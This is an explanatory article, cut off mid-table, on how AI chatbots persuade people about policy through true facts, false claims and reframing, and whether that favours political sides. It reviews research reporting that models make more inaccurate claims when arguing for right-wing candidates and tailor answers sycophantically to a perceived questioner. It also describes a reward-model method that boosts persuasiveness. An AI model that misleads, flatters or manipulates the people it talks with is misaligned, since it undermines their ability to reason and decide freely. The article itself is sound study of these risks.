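# How AI persuades with true facts, false claims and reframing, and whether it favours some political views

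## True information, false claims, reframing, and what it means to favour a side

AI persuasion is the use of generative AI to change what people believe or do. Most research on it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text and reply to what users type. Anyone who runs such a model can instruct it to argue for a candidate or policy, which makes it an assigned persuader. Chen, Kalla and Le (*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, 2026) ran two experiments with 19,145 online participants and found that short conversations with leading models changed opinions on the minimum wage and immigration more than campaign advertisements did.

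Researchers disagree about whether AI models persuade people through true facts, false claims, or the way they present facts that people already have. They also disagree about whether the effects help the left or the right, partly because "partisan effect" has at least five meanings.

### Three messages about one policy

The US federal minimum wage has been $7.25 an hour since 2009. A 2023 bill would have raised it in yearly steps to $17 by July 2029. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), the nonpartisan agency that estimates the effects of bills for Congress, estimated this one's in *The Budgetary and Economic Effects of S. 2488* (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Sanders minimum wage bill would reduce poverty by 400,000* (2023) reported the CBO's central estimates as 400,000 fewer people in poverty and 700,000 fewer jobs (about 0.4% of the workforce).

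Suppose an assigned persuader has to argue for the rise. It could supply true information:

> The federal minimum wage has been $7.25 since 2009. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that raising it to $17 would mean 400,000 fewer people in poverty and 700,000 fewer jobs. Most low-wage workers would earn more, and that gain is worth the lost jobs.

It could make a false claim:

> The Congressional Budget Office studied a $17 minimum wage and found that it would not cost a single job.

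Or, with a reader who has already seen both of CBO's figures, it could reframe them:

> Those lost jobs come to 0.4% of the workforce. In other words, 99.6% of jobs would still be there.

True information persuades by adding accurate facts to what a person knows. A false claim is a checkable statement that is wrong, whether somebody invented it on purpose or a model produced it by mistake. Reframing changes what people conclude from facts by altering the emphasis, context, order or wording, without stating anything false. The message about the 99.6% is reframing, because readers could work out that figure by subtraction. An opponent of the rise could reframe the same estimates by saying that seven jobs would be lost for every four people who leave poverty.

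Whether a fact informs or reframes depends partly on the reader. The 400,000 figure gives new information to someone who has never heard the estimate, but only changes the emphasis for someone who has. Choosing facts blurs the line further, because a persuader who picks which facts to add also picks which to leave out. Bobby Scott, a Democratic congressman, supported the bill. When CBO's report appeared, his office stressed the drop in poverty and the raise that up to 19 million workers would get, in *Raise the Wage Act Will Lift 400,000 People Out of Poverty* (2023). The Washington Examiner's *Four ways a $17 minimum wage would add insult to injury*, which was hostile to the bill, opened its list of harms with the estimated loss of 700,000 jobs.

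Columnists were still arguing in this way in December 2026. In The Week's *Can anyone live on $7.25 an hour?* (2026), a digest of press opinion, Michael Hiltzik of the *Los Angeles Times* points out that the minimum wage would be $11.33 if it had kept up with inflation, that its buying power has shrunk to $4.64, and that it still applies in 20 states with 129 million people. Michael Saltsman, in *The Wall Street Journal*, replies that only about 0.1% of hourly workers earn $7.25. None of these statements contradicts another. Hiltzik's two dollar figures even describe the same fact, a rise in prices of about 56%, first as an increase the wage should have had and then as a loss of buying power.

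### True claims and true conclusions

Fact-checkers usually judge claims rather than the conclusions people draw from them. A persuader who writes that prices have tripled since 2009 makes a false claim in support of a true conclusion, that $7.25 buys less than it did. A true claim can also lead to a false conclusion. CBO's *How Increasing the Federal Minimum Wage Could Affect Employment and Family Income* reports in a single sentence that many studies have found little or no effect of minimum-wage rises on employment and that many others have found substantial job losses. A reader who hears only the first finding may wrongly conclude that economists have settled the matter.

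Paltering, the deceptive form of reframing, is the use of true statements to create a false impression. David Rand, a senior author of two papers on AI persuasion, warned in a report carried by AIhub that "even arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". The columnists' figures show how hard such cases are to judge. Saltsman's 0.1% may suggest that raising the minimum wage would affect almost nobody, but a $17 minimum would also raise pay for people who now earn $9 or $14. Hiltzik's 129 million is the entire population of the 20 states, and few of those people earn the minimum. Whether either man is paltering depends on what he meant readers to think, which cannot be determined from his sentences alone.

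This matters for how researchers score accuracy. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used a language model with web search to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and checked a subset of the ratings against those of professional fact-checkers. This method would rate the "not a single job" message as inaccurate but the "many studies" message as accurate, regardless of what readers concluded from it.

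Some conclusions cannot be fact-checked. Whether Congress should raise the minimum wage depends on how a person weighs lifting 400,000 people out of poverty against losing 700,000 jobs, and two people who accept every figure can still disagree. An experiment on whether truth itself persuades therefore needs conclusions that are factually true or false, but most political campaigning is about conclusions that facts alone cannot settle.

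### Persuasion and manipulation

Manipulation influences people by bypassing or impairing their reasoning, while rational persuasion offers them reasons and evidence they can examine and reject. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, draws nearly the same distinction and treats deception, the deliberate causing of false beliefs, as a special case of manipulation.

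Philosophers have not agreed on how to define manipulation. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018; current version March 2026) sorts the main proposals into those that define it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each proposal misses some cases. For example, nagging is manipulative but hardly hidden, and peer pressure can work without any false belief.

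The disagreement matters most for reframing. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation when told it has a 90% survival rate than when told it has a 10% fatality rate. Defenders of such framing argue that a surgeon has to use one wording or the other, so choosing the more effective one cannot be manipulation. The encyclopedia compares this to a crowded subway car, where passengers cannot help bumping into one another, but that does not excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. The same argument applies to the message about the 99.6% of jobs. A persuader who gave both wordings would at least let the reader compare them, though one would still have to come first.

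Falsehood and manipulation therefore overlap but are not the same. A model that misstates CBO's estimate by mistake misinforms the reader, but it hasn't manipulated them under definitions that require an intention to mislead. A message such as "decent people made up their minds about this long ago" contains nothing to fact-check and uses guilt and conformity to persuade. Akbulut and colleagues accordingly measure how often a model uses manipulative tactics (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs or actions change (efficacy).

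### How an experiment measures a persuasion effect

The persuasion effect is the difference in average opinion between people exposed to the persuader and a comparison group, measured after the exposure. Hackenburg and colleagues measured it in points on a 0-to-100 scale, where 0 means complete disagreement with a political statement and 100 means complete agreement.

Take 1,000 people who rate the statement that the minimum wage should rise to $15. A random draw sends 500 of them to talk with the chatbot and 500 to watch a video about something else. Because chance alone decides who goes where, the groups should be alike on average in party and income, and also in everything nobody thought to ask about. Say both begin at 50. Afterwards the chatbot group averages 61 and the comparison group 52, so the persuasion effect is

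61 − 52 = 9 points.

The chatbot group rose by 11 points, but the comparison group rose by 2 without any persuasion, perhaps because people answer differently when asked a question a second time. Those 2 points are not part of the chatbot's effect.

The random draw also leaves some error. If individual answers have a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error of the difference is √(30²/500 + 30²/500), or about 1.9 points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 5 to 13. Researchers can narrow this interval by adjusting for what each person thought beforehand, as Chen and colleagues did.

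An average shift of 9 points could mean that everyone moved 9 points, or that one person in ten moved 90 and the rest didn't move. The average also doesn't distinguish opinions changed by evidence from opinions changed by guilt. Its size depends on the comparison group too. Hackenburg and colleagues compared persuasive conversations with none, whereas the comparison group of Akbulut and colleagues read information cards that already favoured one option. Akbulut and colleagues' results therefore show how much more a conversation moves people than slanted reading does. This is a harder test, so the two sets of numbers aren't directly comparable.

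### Five meanings of "partisan effect"

A claim that AI persuasion favours one side can mean that:

- one side's voters are easier to move;
- arguments for one side move people more;
- models say more false things when they argue for one side;
- models lean one way when nobody has asked them to;
- one side uses the tools more, or reaches more people with them.

The table gives five invented cases. In each row a single thing differs between left and right and the rest is level.

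| What differs | Points moved: left / right voters | Points moved by left / right arguments | False claims per 100, arguing left / right | Unprompted answers leaning left / right, per 100 | People reached by left / right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voters | 6 / 12 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 10 | 30 / 30 | 1m / 1m |
| Arguments | 9 / 9 | 12 / 6 | 10 / 10 | 30 / 30 | 1m / 1m |
| Accuracy | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 20 | 30 / 30 | 1m / 1m |
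| Slant | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 10 | 50 / 10 | 1m / 1m |
| Reach | 9 / 9 | 9 / 9 | 10 / 10 | 30 / 30 | 0.5m / 2m |

Differences between voters are easy to confuse with differences between arguments, because many experiments have the chatbot argue against whatever the participant already thinks. Suppose right-leaning voters move 12 points whatever argument they hear, and left-leaning voters move 6. In such an experiment, right-leaning voters hear left-wing arguments and move 12 points, while left-leaning voters hear right-wing arguments and move 6. The results would be the same if all voters responded alike, but left-wing arguments moved people 12 points and right-wing arguments moved them 6.

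In the second experiment by Chen and colleagues, which used this design, models persuaded people more when they argued for the Democratic position across the two issues tested. The researchers say they cannot tell whether the arguments or the voters explain this, and add that the people they recruited or the issues they chose might be responsible.

On the minimum wage alone, whether AI moved opponents or supporters more depends on how opinion is measured. When the researchers reduced answers to a yes or no, Claude Sonnet 4.5 shifted 20% of opponents towards a $15 minimum and 16% of supporters away from it, relative to people who had watched an unrelated video. On the full five-point scale, supporters moved more, by 0.70 of a point compared with 0.41 for opponents. The other three models showed the same reversal. The yes-or-no measure counts only people who switch sides, while the five-point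 scale also counts smaller shifts, such as a supporter moving from "strongly agree" to "agree". The yes-or-no gaps between the two groups were smaller than their margins of error, so the minimum-wage result is weak evidence for an advantage on the left.

A cleaner design also randomises the direction of the argument, so that some people on each side hear their own side's case. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) did this and found that models persuaded people in both directions. But someone who starts at 95 out of 100 can rise by only 5 points, so even a strong argument can look weak.

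An accuracy gap is a difference in factual accuracy between models that argue for opposing sides. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found one in the United States, Canada and Poland, where models made more inaccurate claims when they argued for candidates on the right. Such a gap does not necessarily win votes for either side. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth", Rand told Science News for *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. If he is right, both sides' models can move people by 9 points, as in the table, while one side's listeners end up with twice as many errors.

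Unprompted slant is a lean in a model's answers that nobody instructed it to have. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) reports that six models lean left, and that the lean changes with who seems to be asking. When the prompt described the questioner as a conservative Republican, every model's answers moved right, by 0.060 to 0.092 on the paper's index. Describing a progressive questioner moved them further left by only 0.003 to 0.017. The paper attributes this pattern to sycophancy, a tendency to fit answers to the person asking. If so, a single score for a model's politics partly reflects the questioner's apparent politics.

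A slanted model may still argue either side equally well when told to. It may also persuade people without being told to. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice experiment about feminism, conversations moved people towards the answer "not far enough" even when the model had no instruction to persuade. When the models did have that instruction, they were more effective on one side than the other. The researchers suspect that models make weaker arguments when told to argue against their own lean. That would link slant to persuasive strength, but it is a hypothesis about one topic.

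A side's reach depends mostly on money, organisation and access. In the last row of the table, each side's chatbot moves a listener by 9 points. In an electorate of 10 million, the right's 2 million conversations shift average opinion by 1.8 points and the left's 500,000 shift it by 0.45, for a net shift of 1.35 points to the right. The right would stay ahead even if its arguments moved each listener by only 4 points. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that groups with privileged access to the most persuasive training methods could gain this kind of advantage. But they also trained a small, freely available model to persuade about as well as a version of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, which suggests that groups without such access could compete.

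## What theories of persuasion predict

Suppose a chatbot accurately tells a firm opponent of a $17 minimum wage that the Congressional Budget Office expects it to lift 400,000 people out of poverty. Some psychologists and political scientists expect the opponent to argue back and keep their view, or even to oppose the rise more strongly. Others expect the opponent to become slightly more favourable to the rise, shifting about as much as a supporter would. A third group says the effect depends on how carefully the person reads. Economists also consider that the chatbot chose that fact and left out others.

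### Do people resist unwelcome facts?

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a person's goals. *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990) distinguishes accuracy goals from directional goals. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and think harder about the evidence. Those with a directional goal want a particular answer, so they search their memory for facts that support it, without noticing that the search is one-sided. For example, someone who wants to believe they will do well at university may recall more past successes than failures. But people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits" (Kunda, 1990), and strong arguments can force them to accept conclusions they dislike.

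Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, applied this to politics. They expected people with strong views to rate arguments they agree with as stronger, spend more effort arguing against the others, and seek out sources on their own side. These habits should make people's views more extreme even after they have seen a balanced set of arguments. The effect should be greatest among the politically knowledgeable, who can think of more counterarguments. Taber and Lodge reported all of these patterns in two experiments on affirmative action and gun control, with 262 students. If they are right, a chatbot that presents many facts should have little effect on partisans who oppose its position, or push them further away, and should be least persuasive to the best informed of them.

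In *Persuasion in Parallel*, Coppock (2022) argues for the informational, or quasi-Bayesian, view that partisans on both sides move in the direction of new information by roughly the same amount. In a 2019 draft of the book, Coppock puts the typical effect of an advertisement or opinion piece at about 5 percentage points, of which a third to a half remains after ten days. In one experiment, people read a newspaper column by the Republican senator Rand Paul in favour of a 14.5% flat tax. Democrats and Republicans started more than a point apart on a seven-point scale, and the column moved both groups towards the flat tax by between half a point and a full point. Coppock thinks false information persuades people in the same way, so on this view true claims have no advantage over false ones.

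Coppock accepts that people dislike unwelcome evidence and argue against it, but disputes that this makes them more extreme. Taber and Lodge let participants choose which arguments to read before measuring how their opinions changed, and participants mostly chose arguments for their own side. Someone who reads mainly arguments for gun control and then supports it more strongly may have been persuaded by those arguments. Coppock points to a 2010 follow-up by Redlawsk and colleagues, who randomly varied how much unwelcome information participants saw. Small amounts had no clear effect, and larger amounts moved people's opinions in the direction of the information.

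A low opinion of unwelcome evidence also does not prove that somebody is reasoning towards a desired conclusion. Coppock imagines a climate sceptic who thinks that only 5% of studies are good, and that 1% of good studies and 95% of poor ones would conclude that climate change is real. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, then gives a study with that conclusion a 0.05% chance of being good. A study that called climate change a hoax would have a 51% chance. The sceptic applies the rule correctly, but to badly mistaken starting beliefs.

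The theories are hard to tell apart because each can fit many different results. Bayes' rule is consistent with any change of opinion, in either direction, until someone specifies how likely a person thinks the evidence would be if the conclusion were true and if it were false. Coppock's prediction therefore also assumes that people in all parties interpret evidence in much the same way. The theory of motivated reasoning is equally flexible. In *Conversation Among Critics* (Coppock, Mutz and colleagues, 2023), a discussion of Coppock's book, Andrew Little argues that motivated reasoning will often weaken the effect of information without reversing it. John Sides asks how to interpret a case where both parties move the same way but one moves two or three times as far. If partisans in an AI experiment move towards unwelcome facts, that is evidence against a backfire, but motivation may still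 have reduced the movement.

Coppock also excludes group cues, which are signals about which party or kind of person holds a view. Sides and other critics reply that most political messages include such cues. An anonymous chatbot that lists facts about the minimum wage is close to the case Coppock studied, while one that speaks for a party is further from it.

### Careful and superficial reading

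Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981), in *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, proposed two routes to persuasion. People either think through the arguments (the central route) or rely on cues such as who is speaking (the peripheral route). Under the elaboration likelihood model, which is built on this distinction, people take the central route when they are willing and able to think about a message, and the resulting changes in opinion are larger and last longer.

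Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann, in *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by sports stars or ordinary citizens. The quality of the arguments mattered more to students who had a reason to care about the product, while the endorser mattered more to the others.

The number of arguments in a message can be a superficial cue, which complicates any finding that more facts persuade more. *Access to attitude relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) describes an experiment in which people who gave a message little thought agreed with it more when it had nine arguments than when it had three. Hackenburg and colleagues found that models were more persuasive when they made more checkable claims. Participants may have weighed those claims,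 or they may have taken a long list as a sign of a strong case. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying the quality of the claims and keeping their number fixed. If only the number matters, weak or false claims should persuade as well as good ones.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to test whether getting people to engage with a message makes it more persuasive. One experiment, with 1,862 people, was about immigration, and the other, with 1,819, was about teachers' political views in the classroom. Some participants read a single message, either generic or tailored to them. Others had a six-turn conversation in which the model either argued its case or used motivational interviewing, a counselling technique that draws out people's own reasons for change. All four approaches moved opinion by roughly 2.5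 to 4 points, with no clear difference between them, although the experiments were large enough to detect a gap of 2 points. The researchers had expected motivational interviewing to work best and the generic message worst.

This result fits neither theory well. Extra engagement brought no clear gain, although the researchers had predicted one from the elaboration likelihood model. But the interviews changed people's views without giving them any new information or arguments, which a purely informational theory cannot easily explain. Hackenburg and colleagues, by contrast, found conversations 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. One possible reason is that the core arguments in Argyle and colleagues' experiments were much the same in every condition, whereas a model can make more claims in a longer conversation.

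### Choosing which facts to tell

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot lie. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, he assumes the worst about it, so the salesman does best to reveal everything. If the buyer can absorb only a few facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest of those.

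Chatbot users are usually in a worse position than either buyer. They cannot see what the model left out, and they may not know how many facts it could choose from. Milgrom suggested a similar case as a promising extension, in which the buyer cannot verify how many facts the salesman holds, but did not analyse it.

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that a persuader can benefit even when the audience is rational and knows his motives. In its example, a judge knows that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, but the judge understands how the investigation works and the prosecutor must report its results truthfully. To win the most convictions, the prosecutor chooses an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants,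 it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. Each of these 60 is then 50% likely to be guilty, so the judge convicts them all.

However, the judge's average belief is unchanged, because 60 defendants at 50% and 40 at zero still average 30%. In this model a persuader can change how often people do what he wants, but he cannot raise their average belief. That limit holds only for people who "understand how information is generated" (Kamenica, 2019). If a chatbot shifts average beliefs about facts towards whichever side it was told to argue, across many issues, its readers are probably not fully allowing for how it chose its facts.

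An example gives an idea of how much this allowance matters. A reader thinks it 50% likely that a minimum-wage bill would reduce poverty, or odds of 1 to 1. If the favourable facts are independent, and each is 1.5 times as likely to turn up when the bill would reduce poverty as when it would not, then by Bayes' rule each one multiplies the odds by 1.5. An assigned persuader searches the evidence and reports five such facts, all true.

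A reader who ignores the selection treats them as five facts drawn at random. The odds become

1.5⁵ ≈ 7.6,

and the probability is 7.6 / 8.6, or about 88%.

Another reader knows that a determined persuader could always find five favourable facts, whether or not the bill would reduce poverty. This reader is equally likely to see such facts either way, so they multiply the odds by 1 and the reader's estimate stays at 50%.

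Someone in between might discount by half, counting two facts as one. The odds become 1.5²·⁵, or about 2.8, and the probability about 73%. The table extends the calculation to persuaders with four or eight facts.

| How the reader treats the selection | After 4 facts | After 5 facts | After 8 facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 84% | 88% | 96% |
| Discounts by half | 69% | 73% | 84% |
| Knows that many could always be found | 50% | 50% | 50% |

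The persuader says nothing false in any of these cases. The 38-point difference between the top and bottom rows of the middle column comes entirely from what readers assume about how the persuader picked the facts. A warning that the facts are one-sided should therefore shift readers toward the assumptions in the lower rows, if they act on it.

### When true facts favour one side

Suppose the bill's supporters have eight favourable facts and its opponents have four, all equally strong. Each side's chatbot talks to a separate group of readers, who start out 50% sure that the bill would reduce poverty and ignore the fact that the chatbot is selecting its evidence. The supporters' chatbot leaves its readers 96% sure that the bill would reduce poverty, a shift of 46 points. The opponents' chatbot leaves its readers 84% sure that it would not, a shift of 34 points. Both chatbots told the truth.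 Truthful persuasion therefore favours a side when that side has more or stronger facts to choose from and readers take at least some of them at face value.

False claims could close the gap. The opponents' chatbot would also reach 96% if it invented four more facts and readers believed them as readily as the true ones, or if it exaggerated its four facts enough for each to multiply the odds by 2.25. A shortage of favourable facts could therefore explain the accuracy gap that Lin and colleagues found, but this arithmetic does not establish whether it does.

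A truth constraint is an instruction or built-in disposition that makes a model argue only with accurate claims. In this example, applying the same constraint to both sides would stop the opponents' chatbot from catching up, leaving their side about 12 points behind.

Whether that is unfair depends on where the facts came from. If these twelve facts are all the evidence, a reader who saw every one would end at odds of 1.5⁸ / 1.5⁴, or about an 84% probability that the supporters' conclusion is right. The supporters would then have the better case, although their chatbot alone would still make readers too confident. But a longer list may reflect who paid for the research. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to lobbying groups that choose which studies to fund. Such a group can increase the number of true, favourable facts without making its conclusion any more likely to be right.

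The advantage of having more facts can also disappear. If readers can absorb only four facts, both sides reach 84%, unless the side with eight can pick stronger ones. If each side has dozens of true facts, readers will lose patience before either chatbot has used all of them. When Hackenburg and colleagues told GPT-4o to rely on information, it made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, though their method rated only 62% of those claims accurate.

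### Where the arithmetic may fail

Political facts are rarely independent. Hiltzik's two dollar figures for the minimum wage describe the same rise in prices, so a reader who counts both counts one fact twice. If all five facts in the example restated a single one, a reader who ignored how the facts were selected should arrive at 60% rather than 88%. Chatbots can easily produce such restatements.

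Readers may also differ in how they weigh the same fact. If the bill's opponents multiplied their odds by 1.1 for each fact, five facts would take them from 50% to only 62%. If they took each fact as slight evidence against the bill and multiplied by 0.9, they would fall to 37%. Theories of motivated reasoning allow for both the first response, called resistance, and the second, called backfire. Coppock's view implies that the multipliers are similar for everyone.

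Even when the same facts multiply two readers' odds by the same amount, their percentages can move by different amounts. Five facts that take one reader from 10% to 46% take another from 90% to only 99%. A researcher who saw opponents move 36 points and supporters 9 might conclude that opponents are easier to persuade, even though both groups weighed the evidence in the same way.

The example also assumes that every fact is new to the reader. A fact people already know should not persuade them again, so a side whose best evidence is already familiar has less to gain from a truthful chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues cite experiments in which information persuaded voters more when it was about candidates they knew less about. On an issue where one side has dominated the news, true information could therefore favour the other side, even if fewer facts support it.

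The calculation applies to a factual belief, but most campaigns try to influence opinions about policy, which facts alone may not settle. In the discussion of Coppock's book, Little asks, "How can we do Bayes' rule on an attitude?"

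## Experiments on how much factual content persuades

Hackenburg and colleagues concluded that an AI model's persuasiveness depends in large part on how many factual claims it makes. Between December 2024 and May 2025 they ran three experiments in the United Kingdom with 42,357 people. Many joined more than one experiment, so the participant counts add up to 76,977. Most people talked with one of 19 models, which tried to persuade them of one of 707 political positions, such as cutting immigration or lifting the two-child cap on benefits. Of the 697 positions in the main set, about half leaned towards Labour and just under a third towards the Conservatives.

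Before and after the conversation, participants said whether they supported the position, whether they thought it was a bad idea, and whether they expected it to have good consequences. The average of their three answers gave a score from 0 to 100. Most people in the comparison group chatted with a model about something nonpolitical, such as cats or working from home.

### Eight ways to argue

Each persuading model in the main comparison received one of eight prompts at random. The basic prompt was a single instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Under the information prompt, the model had to lead with its best evidence, concentrate on facts the person probably didn't know, cite studies and experts, and build a logical case without relying on emotional appeals. Most of the others came from research on how people persuade each other. In deep canvassing, for example, the persuader asks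 about the other person's views and listens before arguing. Moral reframing, which is narrower than reframing in general, ties a position to values the person already holds.

The table compares the prompts. The points are averages across all three experiments, and the claims come from the third, which used only models from commercial developers.

| Prompt | What the model had to do | Persuasion compared with the basic prompt (points) | Checkable claims per conversation |
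|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Present new facts, evidence and expert opinion | +2.29 | 21.8 |
| Mixed | Switch freely among the other strategies | +1.37 | 12.4 |
| Debate | Combine many kinds of argument and rebut objections | +1.26 | 12.8 |
| Norms | Show that other people agree | +0.04 | 12.0 |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible | 0 | 4.3 |
| Storytelling | Tell stories about individual people | −0.02 | 6.9 |
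| Moral reframing | Appeal to the person's own values | −0.78 | 2.1 |
| Deep canvassing | Ask and listen first, then argue | −1.53 | 2.4 |

The information prompt moved people by 10.60 points, 27% more than the basic prompt's 8.34. People were randomly assigned to the prompts, so the prompts themselves must have caused most of that gap. But besides more facts, the information prompt asked for novelty, named sources and clear explanations, any of which could have helped.

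Deep canvassing and moral reframing scored low when a chatbot used them, but a volunteer on a doorstep may be better at making someone feel heard. Storytelling had an unusual disadvantage because the prompt asked the model to describe somebody it had recently spoken to online, and the model had to make that person up.

### Choosing the best of twelve replies

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. Their most successful method used a reward model, a second model that scores possible replies before the participant sees any of them. It worked in three steps:

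1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, for which they knew how far each person's opinion had moved.
2. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, the second turn and so on, and trained a version of GPT-4o to predict the final change of opinion from each fragment.
3. In new conversations, the persuading model drafted 12 replies at every turn (20 in the third experiment). The reward model scored them all, and the participant received the one with the highest score.

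Using a reward model to choose between draft replies added 2.32 points to a starting effect of 7.3 points for two versions of Llama 3.1, a freely available model from Meta. The smaller Llama gained the most, rising from 5.9 points to 9.0. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models' drafts are more alike, which gives the reward model less to choose between. A simpler method, training Llama to imitate 9,270 successful conversations, added 0.26 points, which could be chance.

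The reward model learned only from participants' reactions, with no instruction to prefer facts. The replies it selected for Llama still contained 1.15 more factual claims per conversation.

### Counting and checking the claims

Information density is the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a model makes in one conversation. To measure it, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o extract the checkable claims from 668,823 messages, leaving out common knowledge. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100, and claims scoring above 50 counted as accurate.

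Two professional fact-checkers also counted claims and rated accuracy by hand for 198 messages. Their average claim counts correlated with the model's at 0.87, and their average accuracy ratings at 0.84. The two fact-checkers' accuracy ratings correlated less with each other, at 0.67, so even experts find these ratings difficult.

The validation has two weaknesses. All 198 messages came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so nobody knows whether the method works as well on messages from the later models, which made far more claims. The researchers also picked messages spread evenly from very inaccurate to very accurate. Correlations tend to be higher in such a sample than in one drawn at random, where most messages are fairly accurate.

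The absolute percentages are less reliable than the differences between conditions. Under the information prompt, GPT-4.5 scored 56% for accuracy in the second experiment and 72% in the third, although both experiments drew on the same set of positions.

### More claims, more persuasion

Prompts that produced more claims generally persuaded people more. The correlation across prompts was 0.77, but because there were only eight prompts, the 95% interval runs from 0.09 (very weak) to 0.99 (almost perfect). Each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion, a more precise estimate with an interval from 0.23 to 0.38.

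The result also held when the researchers replaced the count of claims with participants' own ratings of how much they had learned. These ratings don't depend on GPT-4o's counting, but people may say they learned a lot because they have just changed their minds.

The experiments randomised the prompts, the models and the training methods. They didn't randomise the number of claims, which rose or fell as a consequence of those choices. A simple way to test whether the claims did the work is to see if 0.30 points per claim predicts the other results. For the reward model with Llama, it predicts

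1.15 × 0.30 ≈ 0.35 points,

but the actual gain was 2.32. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, such as better arguments or a better choice of facts. For the information prompt in the third experiment the error goes the other way. The models made 17.5 more claims than under the basic prompt, which should have added about 5.2 points, and the actual gain was 2.8.

In the third experiment, the norms prompt produced nearly three times as many claims as the basic prompt but persuaded people slightly less, by 0.9 of a point. The debate prompt produced about as many claims as the norms prompt and was 2 points more persuasive. Claims about how many people support a policy may be as checkable as claims about what the policy would do, but they are apparently less convincing. The density of claims is therefore a useful predictor of persuasion, but the kind of claim matters too.

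### Making a model write like a person

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), came closer to testing density directly. It compared newer models such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 with human persuaders, including world champion debaters. In the experiments on political opinions, every model received the information prompt.

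In one experiment, some of the models had to match the length and speed of the debaters' messages. They wrote about 55 words per message and took 92 seconds, while the unrestricted models wrote 294 words in under a second. The restricted models made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and were 4.2 points less persuasive. This made them as persuasive as debaters who had spent hours practising against the AI and studying its replies.

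This is better evidence than a correlation across eight prompts, because the researchers randomly assigned the restriction. But the restriction changed several things at once. Participants enjoyed the slower conversations less and felt less understood, and both ratings fell by 6 to 7 points. Their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell by nearly 12 points, as one would expect if information mattered most.

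The restriction also suggests that later claims add less than earlier ones. With 25 fewer claims, persuasion fell by 4.2 points, or about 0.17 points per claim, a little over half the earlier estimate. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that the logarithm of the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, for humans as well as AI. On a logarithmic scale, going from 5 claims to 10 has the same effect as going from 20 to 40. Once they accounted for the number of claims, they no longer detected any advantage for AI over people.

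They offer three possible explanations. Each claim might persuade a little. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person. Or people might take a list's length as a sign of a strong case, as readers who gave a message little thought seemed to do in the experiment with three and nine arguments. Their data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

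Newer models may make more claims without any special encouragement. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a study of what happens when chatbots disclose that they are trying to persuade, reused a persuasion prompt and 60 of the positions from the British experiments. It reports 2.01 claims per message, compared with 0.70 across the earlier experiments. The most obvious reason is that it used a newer model, but the comparison wasn't controlled.

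### Fewer words or fewer facts

Shorter messages usually contain fewer facts, so it is hard to tell whether people respond to the facts or to the amount of text. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) tried to separate these effects in *Just the Facts*, which reports two experiments with 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, and a model then argued against the theory.

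In one condition, the model had to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive, which roughly halved their length. Neither this nor telling the model to inform people rather than persuade them clearly weakened the effect. The effect shrank substantially only when the model had to persuade without evidence or reasoning. In experiments about elections, Lin and colleagues also found that models were less persuasive without facts.

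The result of the concise condition may still be compatible with the finding that more claims persuade more, because a model that has to be brief can drop its weakest material and keep the facts that answer the person's own reasons. The experiment was also too small to settle the matter. Costello and colleagues chose their sample sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a reduction of a quarter.

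In the condition without facts, the model could not use evidence, counterarguments or reasoning, so the result shows that substance matters but not how much of it has to be factual. Evidence may also have more influence on beliefs about facts, such as the belief that the moon landings were faked, than on views about taxes, which depend partly on a person's values.

### The cost in accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues rated 81% of the claims in their experiments as accurate. The most persuasive setups tended to produce less accurate claims. The table shows four models from the third experiment, first under the seven other prompts and then under the information prompt.

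| Model | Claims per conversation: other prompts / information | Accurate claims: other prompts / information | Persuasion effect in points: other prompts / information |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | 2.9 / 10.9 | 90% / 84% | 8.5 / 10.4 |
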